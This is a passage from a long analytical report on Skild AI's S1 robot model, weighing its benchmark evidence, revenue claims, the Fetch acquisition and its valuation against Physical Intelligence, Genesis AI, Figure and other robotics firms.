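*Introducing S1* also claims that, with enough demonstrations of a task, a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a post-trained foundation model. If true, this could count against robot foundation models in general, because a company with one unchanging job and plenty of data would gain little from an expensive general model. Pre-training would help mainly where jobs change often. Skild AI uses the claim to argue that the real purpose of pre-training is to make in-context learning possible.

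The paper it cites offers only indirect support. *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which Pathak co-authored, studied whether cheap robot arms perform better when they can sense force. The researchers estimated the force on each joint from the motor's current, then trained policies to focus on the moments just before and during contact. They collected 250 demonstrations for each of five delicate tasks, such as fitting belts around pulleys and screwing on caps, and tested each policy 20 times per task.

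With extra training on the moments just before contact, the policies completed an average of 82% of the stages of each task. This shows that a fairly small policy can learn precise work from a few hundred examples. But the experiment doesn't establish Skild AI's claim, because the researchers didn't compare their policies with a post-trained foundation model. The policies also weren't entirely untrained at the start, since they used an existing image-recognition network to process camera images. The claim may well be correct, and it is notable that a company selling a foundation model would make it.

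Skild AI's own results only partly fit the idea. Extra demonstrations raised the written-prompt policy's success on unseen tasks from 9% to 86%, above the video-prompted policy's 66%. But the written-prompt policy had already been pre-trained, and the post reports no results for a policy trained from scratch on the same 2,000 examples. That test would have shown directly how much the 100,000 hours of pre-training contributed.

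### Outside tests

Some robot models have been tested independently. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared policies on the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies and hid their identities from the evaluator. The evaluator arranged some objects, wrote an instruction and ran both policies from nearly identical starting positions, then scored their progress and chose the better one.

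The evaluators made 612 of these comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The blind comparisons came closer to the ranking from all these runs than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This is a reason to be careful with any company's in-house benchmark, because a small set of tasks in familiar surroundings can misrepresent a model meant to work anywhere.

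None of the seven policies in the original study came from Skild AI, which is unsurprising because the researchers used publicly available ones. Skild could still take part without sharing its model's weights, because developers run their policies on their own servers.

Nvidia, an investor in Skild AI, runs a separate benchmark called RoboLab, which tests policies in simulation. On 5 December 2026, its leaderboard listed 21 policies, again none from Skild AI. The best policy completed 86.0% of its attempts, while π0.5, a well-known model from Physical Intelligence, completed 28.0%. These figures are for whole tasks, so they aren't comparable with S1's success rate per step.

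Public rankings also have weaknesses. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton found that no model dominated across three leaderboards, and that most of the tasks on two of them, RoboLab and RoboArena, involved picking things up and putting them down. Some teams had also tried to game RoboArena by volunteering as evaluators and then leaving assigned comparisons unfinished. Rankings can also change quickly, as an Nvidia model led RoboLab when Paxton wrote, but ten others had overtaken it by early December.

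These benchmarks also wouldn't test much of what Skild AI claims for S1. RoboArena and RoboLab give policies written instructions, so they don't test learning from a video, and RoboArena uses only one type of arm. Skild AI could still enter a version of S1 that follows written instructions. S1 is hard for outsiders to examine in other ways because Skild AI released it without weights, a programming interface or a research paper, according to van Weelie. A more relevant test would let a university choose the tasks, film its own demonstrations and count how often S1 completes the tasks without help.

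## How much business stands behind the price?

Paying customers are some outside evidence that the robots work, because a factory has little reason to keep paying for one that doesn't. In September 2026, Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* announced run-rate revenue of $100 million and more than 60 paying customers, ten months after the company's first commercial deployment. These figures are better evidence than a video, but Skild AI publishes no financial accounts, and the $100 million could come from several quite different kinds of business.

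### What customers buy

Skild AI's main product is the Skild Brain, which it fine-tunes on small amounts of data from real robots, but making the model reliable at a particular job can take a long time. In 2025 the company needed a week to get its model to cook one egg, then two months to make it cook different eggs reliably in different setups. Either customers pay for work like that, which makes some of the revenue engineering fees, or Skild AI bears the cost.

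The company also sells complete robot systems. In spring 2026 it acquired a business formerly called Fetch Robotics, which gave it its own line of warehouse robots. Its customers use robots to move goods, make deliveries, guard sites and prepare food, and to work in factories and data centres.

Skild AI attributed 10% of its revenue to "mobility" and 4% to Fetch products, or about $10 million and $4 million a year at the September rate. It didn't define mobility or break down the other 86%. If mobility means robots that walk or drive around, for example to inspect a site, most of the rest presumably comes from robot arms and the work of setting them up. In that case, little of Skild AI's revenue comes from walking skills, for which it had the best published evidence in January.

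### Named customers and hardware partners

Skild AI has named only a few of its 60 customers. *Skild AI plans 2027 rollout for S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) lists two more places where Gupta said the technology was in use.

| Customer or site | Work | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn and Nvidia, Houston | Assembling Nvidia's Blackwell AI systems | "Deploying" |
| Sumitomo Wiring Systems | Making wire harnesses, the bundles of cable in vehicles | "Working towards deploying" S1 |
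| Mitsui & Co. | Commercial kitchens | "Piloting" S1 |
| Pittsburgh International Airport | Not specified | In use |
| Cafés in Tokyo | Not specified | In use |

The Houston project is the most advanced one that Skild AI has described in any detail. In March, Reuters reported that the companies called it an early commercial deployment, although Skild AI said in its press release that day only that it was "planning to ship" the software. Nvidia describes one task in which a two-armed robot installs a busbar (a metal bar that carries power) and a limit block, then fastens 16 screws. The work changes with every generation of Nvidia's products, so it fits Skild AI's claim that a general model can spare a factory from reprogramming its robots. But Nvidia has also invested in Skild AI and supplies much of its computing technology, so it is a less independent customer than Sumitomo or Mitsui.

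Nvidia also describes the 60 as "deployment partnerships" rather than paying customers. A company that pays for a small trial could fit both descriptions, but neither shows how many of the 60 have put robots into regular service.

Skild AI's hardware partners are ABB Robotics and two subsidiaries of the American company Teradyne, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, the second of which makes wheeled robots. All three plan to build the Skild Brain into their products. A factory could then buy an arm with the software included, and Skild AI would not have to find every customer itself. These agreements could eventually matter more than any single customer, but Skild AI has not reported how many robots its partners have sold this way.

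### The acquisition of Fetch Robotics

Skild AI bought Fetch from Zebra Technologies, an American maker of barcode scanners and handheld computers, in a deal announced on 15 April 2026. Fetch, founded in 2014, was an early maker of mobile robots that find their own way around warehouses. According to *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (Oitzman, 2026), Skild AI planned to support the Fetch robots already in use, sell new ones and add the Skild Brain to them. Pathak told Oitzman that Skild AI bought Fetch mainly for its team, which had years of experience deploying robots.

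The deal also included Symmetry, a program that coordinates robots with warehouse staff, who get their next task from wearable devices. Skild AI (2026) wrote that it would extend Symmetry to many more types of robot and to other industries. Pathak said in Bloomberg's *Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies’ Robotics Automation Unit* (2026) that with this software, Skild AI could control large groups of robots at once and even run a whole warehouse.

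Zebra Technologies announced that it had received cash and a stake in Skild AI. The total was about $20 million: $9 million in cash, $9 million in shares and $2 million held back for a year in case of claims. Zebra had paid nearly 15 times as much, $291 million, for Fetch in 2021, and had said in December 2025 that it was winding the business down.

If Fetch products bring in $4 million a year, Skild AI paid about five times revenue for the business. Skild AI's own investors had paid a far higher multiple. Zebra was eager to sell, so the sale price is a poor guide to what a healthy robotics company is worth. Still, Fetch had customers and a well-known product, and its price fell by 93% in under five years.

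The acquisition also makes Skild AI's customer growth harder to interpret. Popa, citing Bloomberg, reported that more than 60 companies were running its software, up from eight earlier in 2026. Some of the new customers may be warehouses that already used Fetch robots. Even if Fetch accounts for only 4% of revenue, it could account for a much larger share of customers. For example, if 30 of the 60 came with Fetch, they would pay an average of about $133,000 a year each, and the other 30 would pay an average of $3.2 million each.

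### Did revenue really triple?

Going from $30 million to $100 million in about eight months is growth of 3.3 times only if both numbers are run-rates. In January Skild AI called the $30 million "live revenue", a phrase with no standard meaning. If the company earned $30 million in under six months of 2025, as Tutova understood, its average annual rate was already above $60 million, and revenue would have grown by less than 1.7 times.

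The $30 million was more likely an annual run rate than revenue earned during 2025. If Skild AI's first commercial deployment came ten months before the September announcement, in November 2025, the company had about seven weeks of the year left. Earning $30 million in that time would mean a rate of more than $200 million a year, over twice what it reported in September. Skild AI could have earned some of the money earlier, from trials or development projects that it doesn't count as commercial deployments, but an annual rate is the simpler explanation.

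It is also unclear how much of the $100 million will recur. Skild AI's subheading uses "ARR", which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, meaning money that customers have agreed to keep paying, such as subscription fees. But the text below it refers to "annual revenue run rate", which could include one-off sales. If Skild AI multiplied one month's revenue by 12, a $2 million sale of robots in that month would add $24 million to the total.

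Skild AI has not disclosed how long its contracts last, whether customers renew them, or how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers or from pilots that could end after a few months. Without this information, outsiders can't judge how much of the revenue will last. The company's profit margins and losses are also private, so outsiders can't tell whether its revenue growth is healthy or comes from charging less than it spends on installing and maintaining robots.

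### The price as a multiple of revenue

The multiple depends on which revenue figure one uses:

| Revenue measure | Annual revenue | $14 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| January figure, read as a run-rate | $30 million | 467 |
| January figure, read as six months of revenue and doubled | $60 million | 233 |
| Rough estimate for the whole of 2026 | $76 million | 184 |
| September run-rate | $100 million | 140 |

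The estimate for 2026 assumes that the run-rate rose steadily from $30 million at the start of January to $100 million on 10 September, then stayed there. Revenue for the year would be higher if growth continued through the autumn, and lower if most of the increase came shortly before the announcement.

Investors sometimes subtract a company's cash before calculating a multiple, to price the business itself. Subtracting the $1.4 billion Skild AI had just raised leaves a valuation of $12.6 billion, or 126 times the September run-rate. With or without that cash, investors were paying mostly for revenue that Skild AI did not yet have.

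### How much revenue does each robot bring in?

Popa says Skild AI's software runs on "hundreds" of robots. Dividing the run-rate by the number of robots gives a rough idea of what the company must be selling. The last column assumes, for illustration, that Skild AI charges $30,000 a year for the software on each robot.

| Robots | Revenue per robot per year | Revenue left after $30,000 per robot for software |
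|---|---|---|
| 300 | $333,000 | $91 million |
| 500 | $200,000 | $85 million |
| 900 | $111,000 | $73 million |

For comparison, Contrary Research wrote in October 2024 that a robot with AI capabilities could cost more than $100,000. That figure is old and covers many kinds of machine, so it is only a rough guide. Even with 900 robots, Skild AI would be taking in more than $100,000 per robot each year. Few customers would pay that much for software alone if they also had to buy the robot.

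Customers might pay $111,000 a year for a robot that Skild AI supplied, installed and repaired. If the robot worked three shifts a day and did the work of three people who each cost their employer $60,000 a year, it would save a factory $180,000 a year in labour. At $200,000 a year, the factory would lose money unless the robot also worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

A good deal of the revenue therefore probably comes from hardware, installation and engineering work, and some perhaps from fees for developing new uses. If only half of the $100 million came from software, the more profitable part, Skild AI's valuation would be 280 times its software revenue.

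The mismatch could also be temporary. Some start-ups count a contract as recurring revenue when the customer signs it, before the product is running. If Skild AI does this, its fleet could catch up with its revenue over the following months. The robot count might also exclude older Fetch machines that don't yet run the Skild Brain. But with 500 robots, removing Fetch's $4 million would lower the average revenue per robot only from $200,000 to $192,000.

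### Are customers already using S1?

Most of the revenue probably comes from models older than S1. When Skild AI introduced S1 in August 2026, it wrote that the model was "already at work with our commercial partners". Pathak told Wessling that S1 was helping the company win customers faster, and that Skild AI would soon show how it was "already helping in production". But in mid-September, after Gupta answered a question about S1 at a conference in Pittsburgh, Crow reported that the model should be ready to install in 2027.

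These statements are compatible if S1 was running at a few customers' sites in 2026 and Skild AI plans to offer it more widely in 2027. Gupta said the company had tested S1 with customers and gave the Nvidia factory as the best example. Sumitomo and Mitsui, the two customers that Skild AI specifically connected with S1, had not reached full deployment either. So the $100 million shows demand for Skild AI's robots and software in general, but is little evidence of whether customers will pay for learning from a single video.

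Gupta's account of the Nvidia factory also shows that production work still takes some training. The earlier model needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy. S1 needed three hours of data, more than the single video it needs for a first attempt, and its accuracy had since risen to 98.9%. Skild AI acknowledges that some jobs need further training to reach the speed and reliability of a production line.

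It isn't clear what the 98.9% measures. If it is the success rate for a whole assembly, about one assembly in 90 would fail. If it applies separately to each of the 16 screws in Nvidia's example, the robot would complete all 16 without a failure only 84% of the time. The figure also leaves out speed, which Skild AI treats as equally important. The company wrote that a 99.9% accurate robot cannot be deployed if it is ten times too slow, because it would hold up every other station on the line.

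### European rules for machines that change after sale

New EU rules will soon apply to such robots. The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and will cover AI-based safety functions and machines with "self-evolving behaviour" for the first time, according to Popa. Manufacturers already have to assess a machine's dangers before selling it. They will also have to consider how its behaviour is meant to change later. If a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes too close, an independent body will have to assess that system.

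Popa may be oversimplifying in presenting a model like S1, which does tasks that were absent from its training data, as the very case the regulation was written for. A new video changes what the robot does but not the model's weights, so a manufacturer could argue that S1 itself has not evolved. The argument would be weaker if Skild AI retrained the model on data from customers' robots and then sent them the new version. A manufacturer could also use a separate, conventional safety system to limit the arm's force and speed regardless of what S1 commanded, which might keep S1 out of the independent assessment.

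The customers and sites that Skild AI has named are in the United States and Japan, so the regulation may have little effect on its current revenue. It will matter more if ABB and Universal Robots, which both sell robots in Europe, start shipping the Skild Brain there.

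## How are other makers of robot foundation models valued?

Among companies that mainly sell a robot model, only Physical Intelligence is valued close to Skild AI. Investors valued it at about $11.5 billion in spring 2026, and by October some of them were discussing a new round at about $20 billion, although the company reportedly had no revenue. The other model makers are valued much lower. The latest valuations of the six smaller companies in this table total about $14 billion, roughly the same as Skild AI's alone.

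| Company | Date | New cash | Valuation | Known revenue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence (in talks) | October 2026 | at least $1 billion | about $20 billion | reportedly none | Model for many robots |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | $1.4 billion | over $14 billion | $100 million run-rate in September | Model for many robots, plus complete robot systems |
| Physical Intelligence | May 2026 | $1.05 billion | $11 billion to $11.5 billion | reportedly none | Model for many robots |
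| Genesis AI | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | — | Model, simulator, robot hands and a robot |
| X Square | June 2026 | — | $2.8 billion | — | Robots and their models |
| AI2 Robotics | June 2026 | — | $2.8 billion | — | Robots and their models |
| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | — | Model for physical work |
| Psibot | July 2026 | — | $1.48 billion | — | Models that predict what will happen around a robot |
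| Eka Robotics | October 2026 | $150 million | $1.45 billion | — (pilots) | Model and gripper that sense force |

### Physical Intelligence's rounds

Former Google DeepMind researchers and academics from Stanford and Berkeley founded Physical Intelligence in 2024. According to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*, the company raised $70 million that March and another $400 million in November at a $2.4 billion valuation. *Physical Intelligence* on the financial-data site DefiLlama gives $2 billion for the November round, probably the pre-money valuation, since the two figures differ by the amount raised.

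A year later, Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in a round led by CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported that the valuation was post-money, meaning it included the new investment. Four months after that, Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) described funding talks at a post-money valuation of more than $11 billion. DefiLlama dates the finished round to 21 May 2026 and lists the valuation as $11 billion, while Bloomberg later reported $11.5 billion. The increases in valuation given below use $11.5 billion and treat every valuation as post-money.

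| Round | Date | New cash | Value after the cash | Step-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | November 2024 | $400 million | $2.4 billion | — |
| Series B | November 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Series C | May 2026 | $1.05 billion | $11.5 billion | 1.9 |
| In talks | October 2026 | at least $1 billion | about $20 billion | 1.7 |

These steps are smaller than Skild AI's last two, each of which multiplied its valuation by about 2.7. Physical Intelligence's valuation grew 4.8 times in the 18 months from November 2024 to May 2026, while Skild AI's grew 9.3 times in the 18 months from July 2024 to January 2026. By the end of those periods, Physical Intelligence had raised about $2.1 billion and Skild AI about $2.2 billion.

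The $20 billion figure for Physical Intelligence comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg in late October. They said existing investors Avenir and Lux Capital were in talks to lead the round, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Nobody seems to have reported by early December that the round had closed, and DefiLlama still listed the May round as the latest on 22 November.

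The delay doesn't mean much yet. The spring round took about eight weeks to go from Bloomberg's report to the date DefiLlama gives for it, and only five and a half weeks had passed since the October report. Leaked prices have also been fairly reliable for these two companies. Reuters correctly reported Skild AI's $14 billion valuation a month early, and the "more than $11 billion" that Bloomberg reported in March was also accurate. Still, the $20 billion valuation is only under discussion, while investors have already put money into Skild AI at $14 billion.

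### Learning from real robots, failures included

Skild AI trained its early models mainly on simulation and videos of people, while Physical Intelligence relies more on recordings from real robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Physical Intelligence trained on demonstrations by many kinds of robot, in laboratories and homes. The training data also included public robot datasets, first-person videos of people, images and text from the web, and recordings of the company's earlier models at work, including failed attempts. The paper doesn't list simulation as a source.

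Failed attempts usually make poor training material because a model that imitates everything it sees also imitates the mistakes. The researchers therefore labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The model learns to connect these labels with the movements. When the robot does a job, the prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

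A test on laundry folding suggests that the labels matter. The team sorted its recordings by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, with and without labels. The model trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse, while more data could make the model trained without labels worse. This is commercially useful for a company with robots in service because even poor performance can produce good training data, although people have to mark the mistakes and score the quality.

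The company's most striking result involves transferring a skill between robots. Most of its folding data came from a pair of small, light arms. The researchers then tested whether π0.7 could fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, which are much longer and heavier and are made by Universal Robots, one of Skild AI's hardware partners. The model's training data included these arms doing other tasks, but never folding laundry.

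π0.7 succeeded in folding shirts with the large arms 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had folded shirts with the small arms but never with the large ones. On average, they completed 90.9% of the task, compared with the model's 85.6%. The model also changed its technique. People steering the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 had the large arms grasp it from straight above, which suits their position better.

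This is closer to what Skild AI promises than anything it has published on handling objects. The comparison with people makes the model look a little better than it should, because the operators were steering an unfamiliar robot for the first time. They would presumably have improved with practice, and someone folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail. Physical Intelligence also ran the test itself, as Skild AI did with S1.

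π0.7 generally succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that were absent from its training data, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. S1's 66% on unseen tasks is in the same range, but it is a rate per step, so we can't use the two numbers to rank the models. Ai and colleagues also admit that they have so much training data that they can't always be sure which tasks are really new.

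The companies also teach robots new tasks differently. A user of S1 films the task once. With π0.7, a person can talk the robot through a long task one step at a time ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). The researchers then used those spoken steps to train a second program to give the instructions automatically. With that program, the robot performed about as well as it had with a live coach. Neither method requires anyone to steer the robot by hand. Filming is probably quicker for a task that is easy to demonstrate, while coaching lets the person respond to what the robot does.

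### Free models and a paid interface

Physical Intelligence has released two of its older models, π0 and π0.5, for anyone to download and modify, while Skild AI has not released S1's weights. This is one reason outsiders know more about Physical Intelligence's weaknesses, such as π0.5's poor result on Nvidia's RoboLab benchmark.

Physical Intelligence's newest models are available only through the company. On 13 October 2026 it opened a test version of a programming interface (API), described in its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). A developer uploads recordings from a robot, and Physical Intelligence trains its model further on them. The finished model usually runs on the company's computers and sends commands to the robot over the internet. The developer then records more examples of the situations where the robot fails and repeats the process.

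One early user, Almond, makes a two-armed robot and wants it to help build copies of itself. After four days of work with the API, the robot could remove rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly. Another company, Actor, used a Physical Intelligence model in a driverless wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. The post gives no success rates for these jobs. Some users also had trouble with their network connections, which is a safety concern because a robot that depends on a distant computer needs a safe way to stop when the connection drops.

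Some partners have been using the models for longer. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), Weave Robotics folds laundry for businesses around San Francisco with an earlier model, π0.6. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the model's pre-training, remote operators stepped in half as often. Weave supplied that figure, which is relative and doesn't show how often the robots still needed help.

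These deployments are consistent with the report that Physical Intelligence has no revenue. Weave's customers pay Weave, and Physical Intelligence may have been supplying its models in return for data and experience. Sacra treats the API as a possible route to sales rather than evidence of a subscription business, and the API launch didn't set a standard price per robot. Skild AI chose to sell earlier and closer to the factory floor, which brings in money but requires more installation work for each customer.

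### Generalist AI, Genesis AI, Eka Robotics and Field AI

Generalist AI's valuation is much closer to Skild AI's in 2024 than to Skild AI's in 2026. Generalist raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation, Dotson (2026) reported on 4 June in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*. The valuation is post-money, according to the Chinese article *李飞飞，投出了一个独角兽* (吕, 2026), so the new investors got 20% of the company. Skild AI's Series A investors probably got the same share. Generalist's founders also have similar credentials to Skild AI's. Two came from Google DeepMind, and the third had worked on robots at Boston Dynamics.

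Genesis AI received a higher valuation in November, $3.5 billion including $500 million in new cash, but it sells more than a model. *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026) lists a robot, human-sized robotic hands, a glove for recording people's movements, and a simulator. Designing these together could make the training data fit the robot better, because the glove can match the shape of the robot's hand. But the company must also pay to make hardware, which Skild AI mostly leaves to others.

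Eka Robotics, founded in 2025, has a narrower product. Its model combines camera images with readings of the forces on the gripper. Co-founder Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at MIT, says vision shows a robot only "roughly where the object is" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Eka Robotics raises $150M for robots that grip by feel*). Eka trains the model mostly by reinforcement learning in simulation, as Skild AI does for walking, and builds its own gripper.

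*又一具身独角兽诞生！融资10亿，a16z、三星都投了* (周, 2026) reports that Eka has a post-money valuation of $1.45 billion. It also reports the company's claims that its robots make about 1,500 picks an hour, compared with about 600 for a person, and succeed more than 95% of the time with objects of up to 1 kg. At exactly 95%, a robot would still miss 75 picks an hour, so a warehouse would need it to notice most misses and try again. The gripper is rated for 5 million cycles, which is about four and a half months of continuous work if each pick is one cycle, but replacing it would be a minor expense because the hardware costs less than $1,000. Eka has several pilot projects with industrial customers. Its valuation suggests that investors will value a company at over a billion dollars if its model does one kind of work quickly, even when the model is far from controlling every type of robot.

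Field AI competes with Skild AI more in inspection and patrols than in assembly. Its software guides robots around construction and industrial sites and estimates its uncertainty about what lies ahead, so that a robot can slow down, take another route or look more closely. The software runs entirely on the robot, which is a practical advantage over Physical Intelligence's hosted models in a tunnel or half-finished building without a reliable connection.

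### X Square, AI2 Robotics and Psibot

Chinese investors and their foreign partners have set lower valuations. X Square and AI2 Robotics each reached $2.8 billion in June (Dotson, 2026, *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding*), a fifth of Skild AI's valuation. Both companies build robots as well as the models that run them, so even these lower valuations include a hardware business.

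Psibot, a Shanghai company, reached a $1.48 billion valuation in July. It builds *world models*, which predict how a scene will change, such as how a table will look after an arm pushes a cup across it. A robot can use these predictions to compare possible actions before it moves. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can also use a small world model, which generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The robot then tries to match that image. These images improved its shirt folding on the unfamiliar arms.

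Psibot's founder said the field's "GPT-2 moment" was two years away, according to *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (Dina, 2026). GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, could write fluent paragraphs but was too unreliable for most practical work. By that comparison, robot models in 2026 were less advanced than language models were three years before ChatGPT. The forecast is cautious for someone raising money, and it is hard to reconcile with a rival's $100 million revenue run-rate unless much of that revenue comes from narrower work than a general model should eventually do.

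The three Chinese companies have a combined valuation of about half Skild AI's. Their lower valuations could reflect weaker technology, but they could equally reflect tougher competition, less available capital or lower expected prices for robots in China.

### Competition from large companies and open models

All these companies face rivals that don't need to make money from robot models. Google DeepMind develops a robot version of its Gemini model. OpenAI is hiring for robotics, and according to The Robot Report it has also invested in Physical Intelligence. The Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot are also entering the field, according to an early December 2026 Financial Times report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Robotics & physical AI*. Both are known for releasing language models that anyone can download, and they may do the same with robot models.

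In 2025 Nvidia released GR00T N1, which it called an open foundation model for humanoids, and it unveiled a successor, GR00T 2, around the start of December 2026. Nvidia sells the computers that train robot models and often the ones that run them, so it can profit from a free model that leads people to build more robots. Skild AI, in which Nvidia has invested, has no comparable product to subsidise a free model. Alibaba's Qwen group also has a robot model, Qwen-VLA. The stated aim in its paper, cited in *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), is to cover many tasks, environments and robot bodies, which is much the same as Skild AI's aim.

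A free model limits what a customer will pay for a better one. The customer compares two options, and the paid model has to leave it at least as well off as the free one:

highest price = extra value of the paid model + cost of adapting and running the free one

Suppose a robot saves a factory $60,000 a year with a paid model and $50,000 with a free one, but the free model requires $10,000 a year in engineers and computing. The factory would pay at most $20,000 a year for the paid model, a third of what the robot saves with it. If the free model improves until the robot saves $58,000 with it, that limit drops to $12,000, even though the paid model is no worse than before.

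Competition can also reduce what Physical Intelligence is able to charge. In December 2026, Multiverse Computing released versions of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's free model, that are 60% smaller and run on a cheap Nvidia computer with too little memory for the original. Multiverse says one of them also scored 30.8% on a public benchmark where π0.5 scored 20.5%. Physical Intelligence doesn't automatically receive anything when another company adapts its model this way. Sacra lists this kind of competition, from open models and large technology companies, among the main risks to Physical Intelligence's pricing.

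Physical Intelligence offers an API as an alternative to adapting an open model. In its announcement, the company argues that adapting one takes computing infrastructure and complicated data pipelines, which many robot companies would rather not build. It is therefore selling convenience as well as a better model. The API could work well for small developers, but a large manufacturer with its own AI team needs it less.

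Open models also benefit the companies they threaten. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Gemma 3, an openly released Google model that could already process images and text. This saved Physical Intelligence from paying to train such a model from scratch, but its competitors can use Gemma 3 too.

Paid models will probably keep some of their value, because a free model doesn't come with installation, safety certification or round-the-clock repairs. Data from working robots may also give the companies with the most customers a lead that outsiders can't copy. Physical Intelligence wrote that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". But if building applications is the hardest part, the companies that do it may also keep most of the money. Skild AI is partly protected because it does some of that work itself.

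### What can a higher price without revenue tell us?

Skild AI and Physical Intelligence have similar goals and have raised similar amounts of money, yet the one with no reported revenue was discussing the higher valuation. This suggests that investors were not valuing the companies mainly on current sales.

Comparing Skild AI with Physical Intelligence is complicated because investors agreed on Skild AI's valuation in the winter, before most of its revenue growth. Physical Intelligence's proposed valuation is 1.7 times its valuation in May. If Skild AI's valuation had risen by the same proportion since January, it would be about $24 billion, again higher than Physical Intelligence's.

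The ranking reverses when the valuations compared are closer in date. In November 2025 investors valued Physical Intelligence at $5.6 billion. About two months later Skild AI, which had sales, announced a valuation 2.5 times as high, at $14 billion, and revenue of about $30 million. The revenue may have helped by showing that customers would pay for the technology. But the $8.4 billion gap was about 280 times Skild AI's revenue, so the amount of sales can explain little of it.

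The same is true of Skild AI's price on its own. Even at 50 times revenue, a very generous multiple, the $100 million run-rate would justify only $5 billion. The other $9 billion would have to come from sales that Skild AI hadn't made yet, and the two companies are much closer to equal on that part of the price.

Most of the reasons investors changed their minds about Physical Intelligence between May and October are private. The only one Bloomberg's sources gave was the API, which had been open for two weeks and had attracted developers with many kinds of robot. Those developers are evidence of demand for the model, but weaker evidence than paying customers would be, because a company commits to very little by trying a test version. Avenir and Lux Capital, like SoftBank at Skild AI, would also gain from a higher price on the shares they already own.

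## How are humanoid-robot companies valued?

In September 2025, investors valued Figure, the California company that builds both a humanoid and the AI that controls it, at $39 billion, about 2.8 times Skild AI's valuation. Other humanoid makers sold shares at much lower valuations in 2026. Agility Robotics agreed to a valuation of $2.5 billion and the British company Humanoid to one of $1.35 billion, both lower than the valuations of Skild AI, Physical Intelligence and Genesis AI.

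### Paying for the body as well as the model

Skild AI mostly leaves building robots to other firms. Figure and Agility each design a robot, write its software and run a factory, so they have to spend much more before a customer pays them anything.

Agility's planned prices show why. Its humanoid, Digit, moves boxes and plastic totes in warehouses. According to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026), Agility expects to lease the next version, Digit 5, for about $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for delivery and set-up, or to sell it for about $200,000 plus fees for software and maintenance. A customer who leases pays little at the start, so Agility has to fund the robot and recover the money slowly. If, for illustration, a robot cost $100,000 to build, the set-up fee and the first nine months of rent would barely cover that, before any repairs, and 1,000 leased robots would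 tie up as much as $100 million. A software company that adds 1,000 robots pays for computing and installation, but somebody else buys the machines.

In return, the maker keeps everything the customer pays. It can design a robot's hand together with the model that moves it, and every robot in service records data from the same body the model will control. But the company depends on one design. If another firm builds a better or cheaper humanoid, Skild AI can run its software on that robot, while Figure has to compete with it.

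Figure's training data suggests that owning the robots may matter less than it seems. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that the company has collected 37.5 million videos through a platform called Index. About 210,000 people in 112 countries upload to it each week, and it brings in 81 minutes of training data every second. That is almost 117,000 hours a day, more than the 100,000 hours in the largest run of Skild AI's video-prompt experiment. These videos come from contributors with cameras, so a company with no robots could pay for the same thing.

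### Figure's jump to $39 billion

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022. In early 2024 the company raised $675 million from investors including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, and TIME put its valuation at $2.6 billion. In September 2025 it announced a Series C of more than $1 billion. The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026) gives the valuation as $39 billion post-money, or about $38 billion before the new investment.

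The step-up from the 2024 round was therefore enormous:

if $2.6 billion included the 2024 cash: 38 ÷ 2.6 = 14.6

if it did not: 38 ÷ 3.275 = 11.6

Skild AI's last two step-ups were about 2.8 and 2.7. Even multiplied together, they come to less than 8.

Figure's Series C investors also bought only 2.6% of the company, if they invested exactly $1 billion, whereas Skild AI's Series C investors received up to 10%. A few enthusiastic buyers can set the price of a stake that small, and we don't know how much more they would have bought at that price.

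### Would $38 billion be a lower price?

In October 2026 The Information reported that Nvidia had discussed investing another $1 billion in Figure. Figure was seeking money at a pre-money valuation of about $38 billion, the same as a year earlier, according to IT之家's account of the report, *黄仁勋焦虑AI需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投10亿美元加码人形机器人企业Figure* (2026).

If Figure raised another $1 billion at the same $39 billion valuation, its price per share would probably be slightly lower. In 2025 investors valued the company at $38 billion before adding $1 billion in cash, which brought the valuation to $39 billion. If new investors valued it at $38 billion before adding their $1 billion, the step-up would be 38 ÷ 39, or 0.97, and each existing share would have lost about 2.6% of its value.

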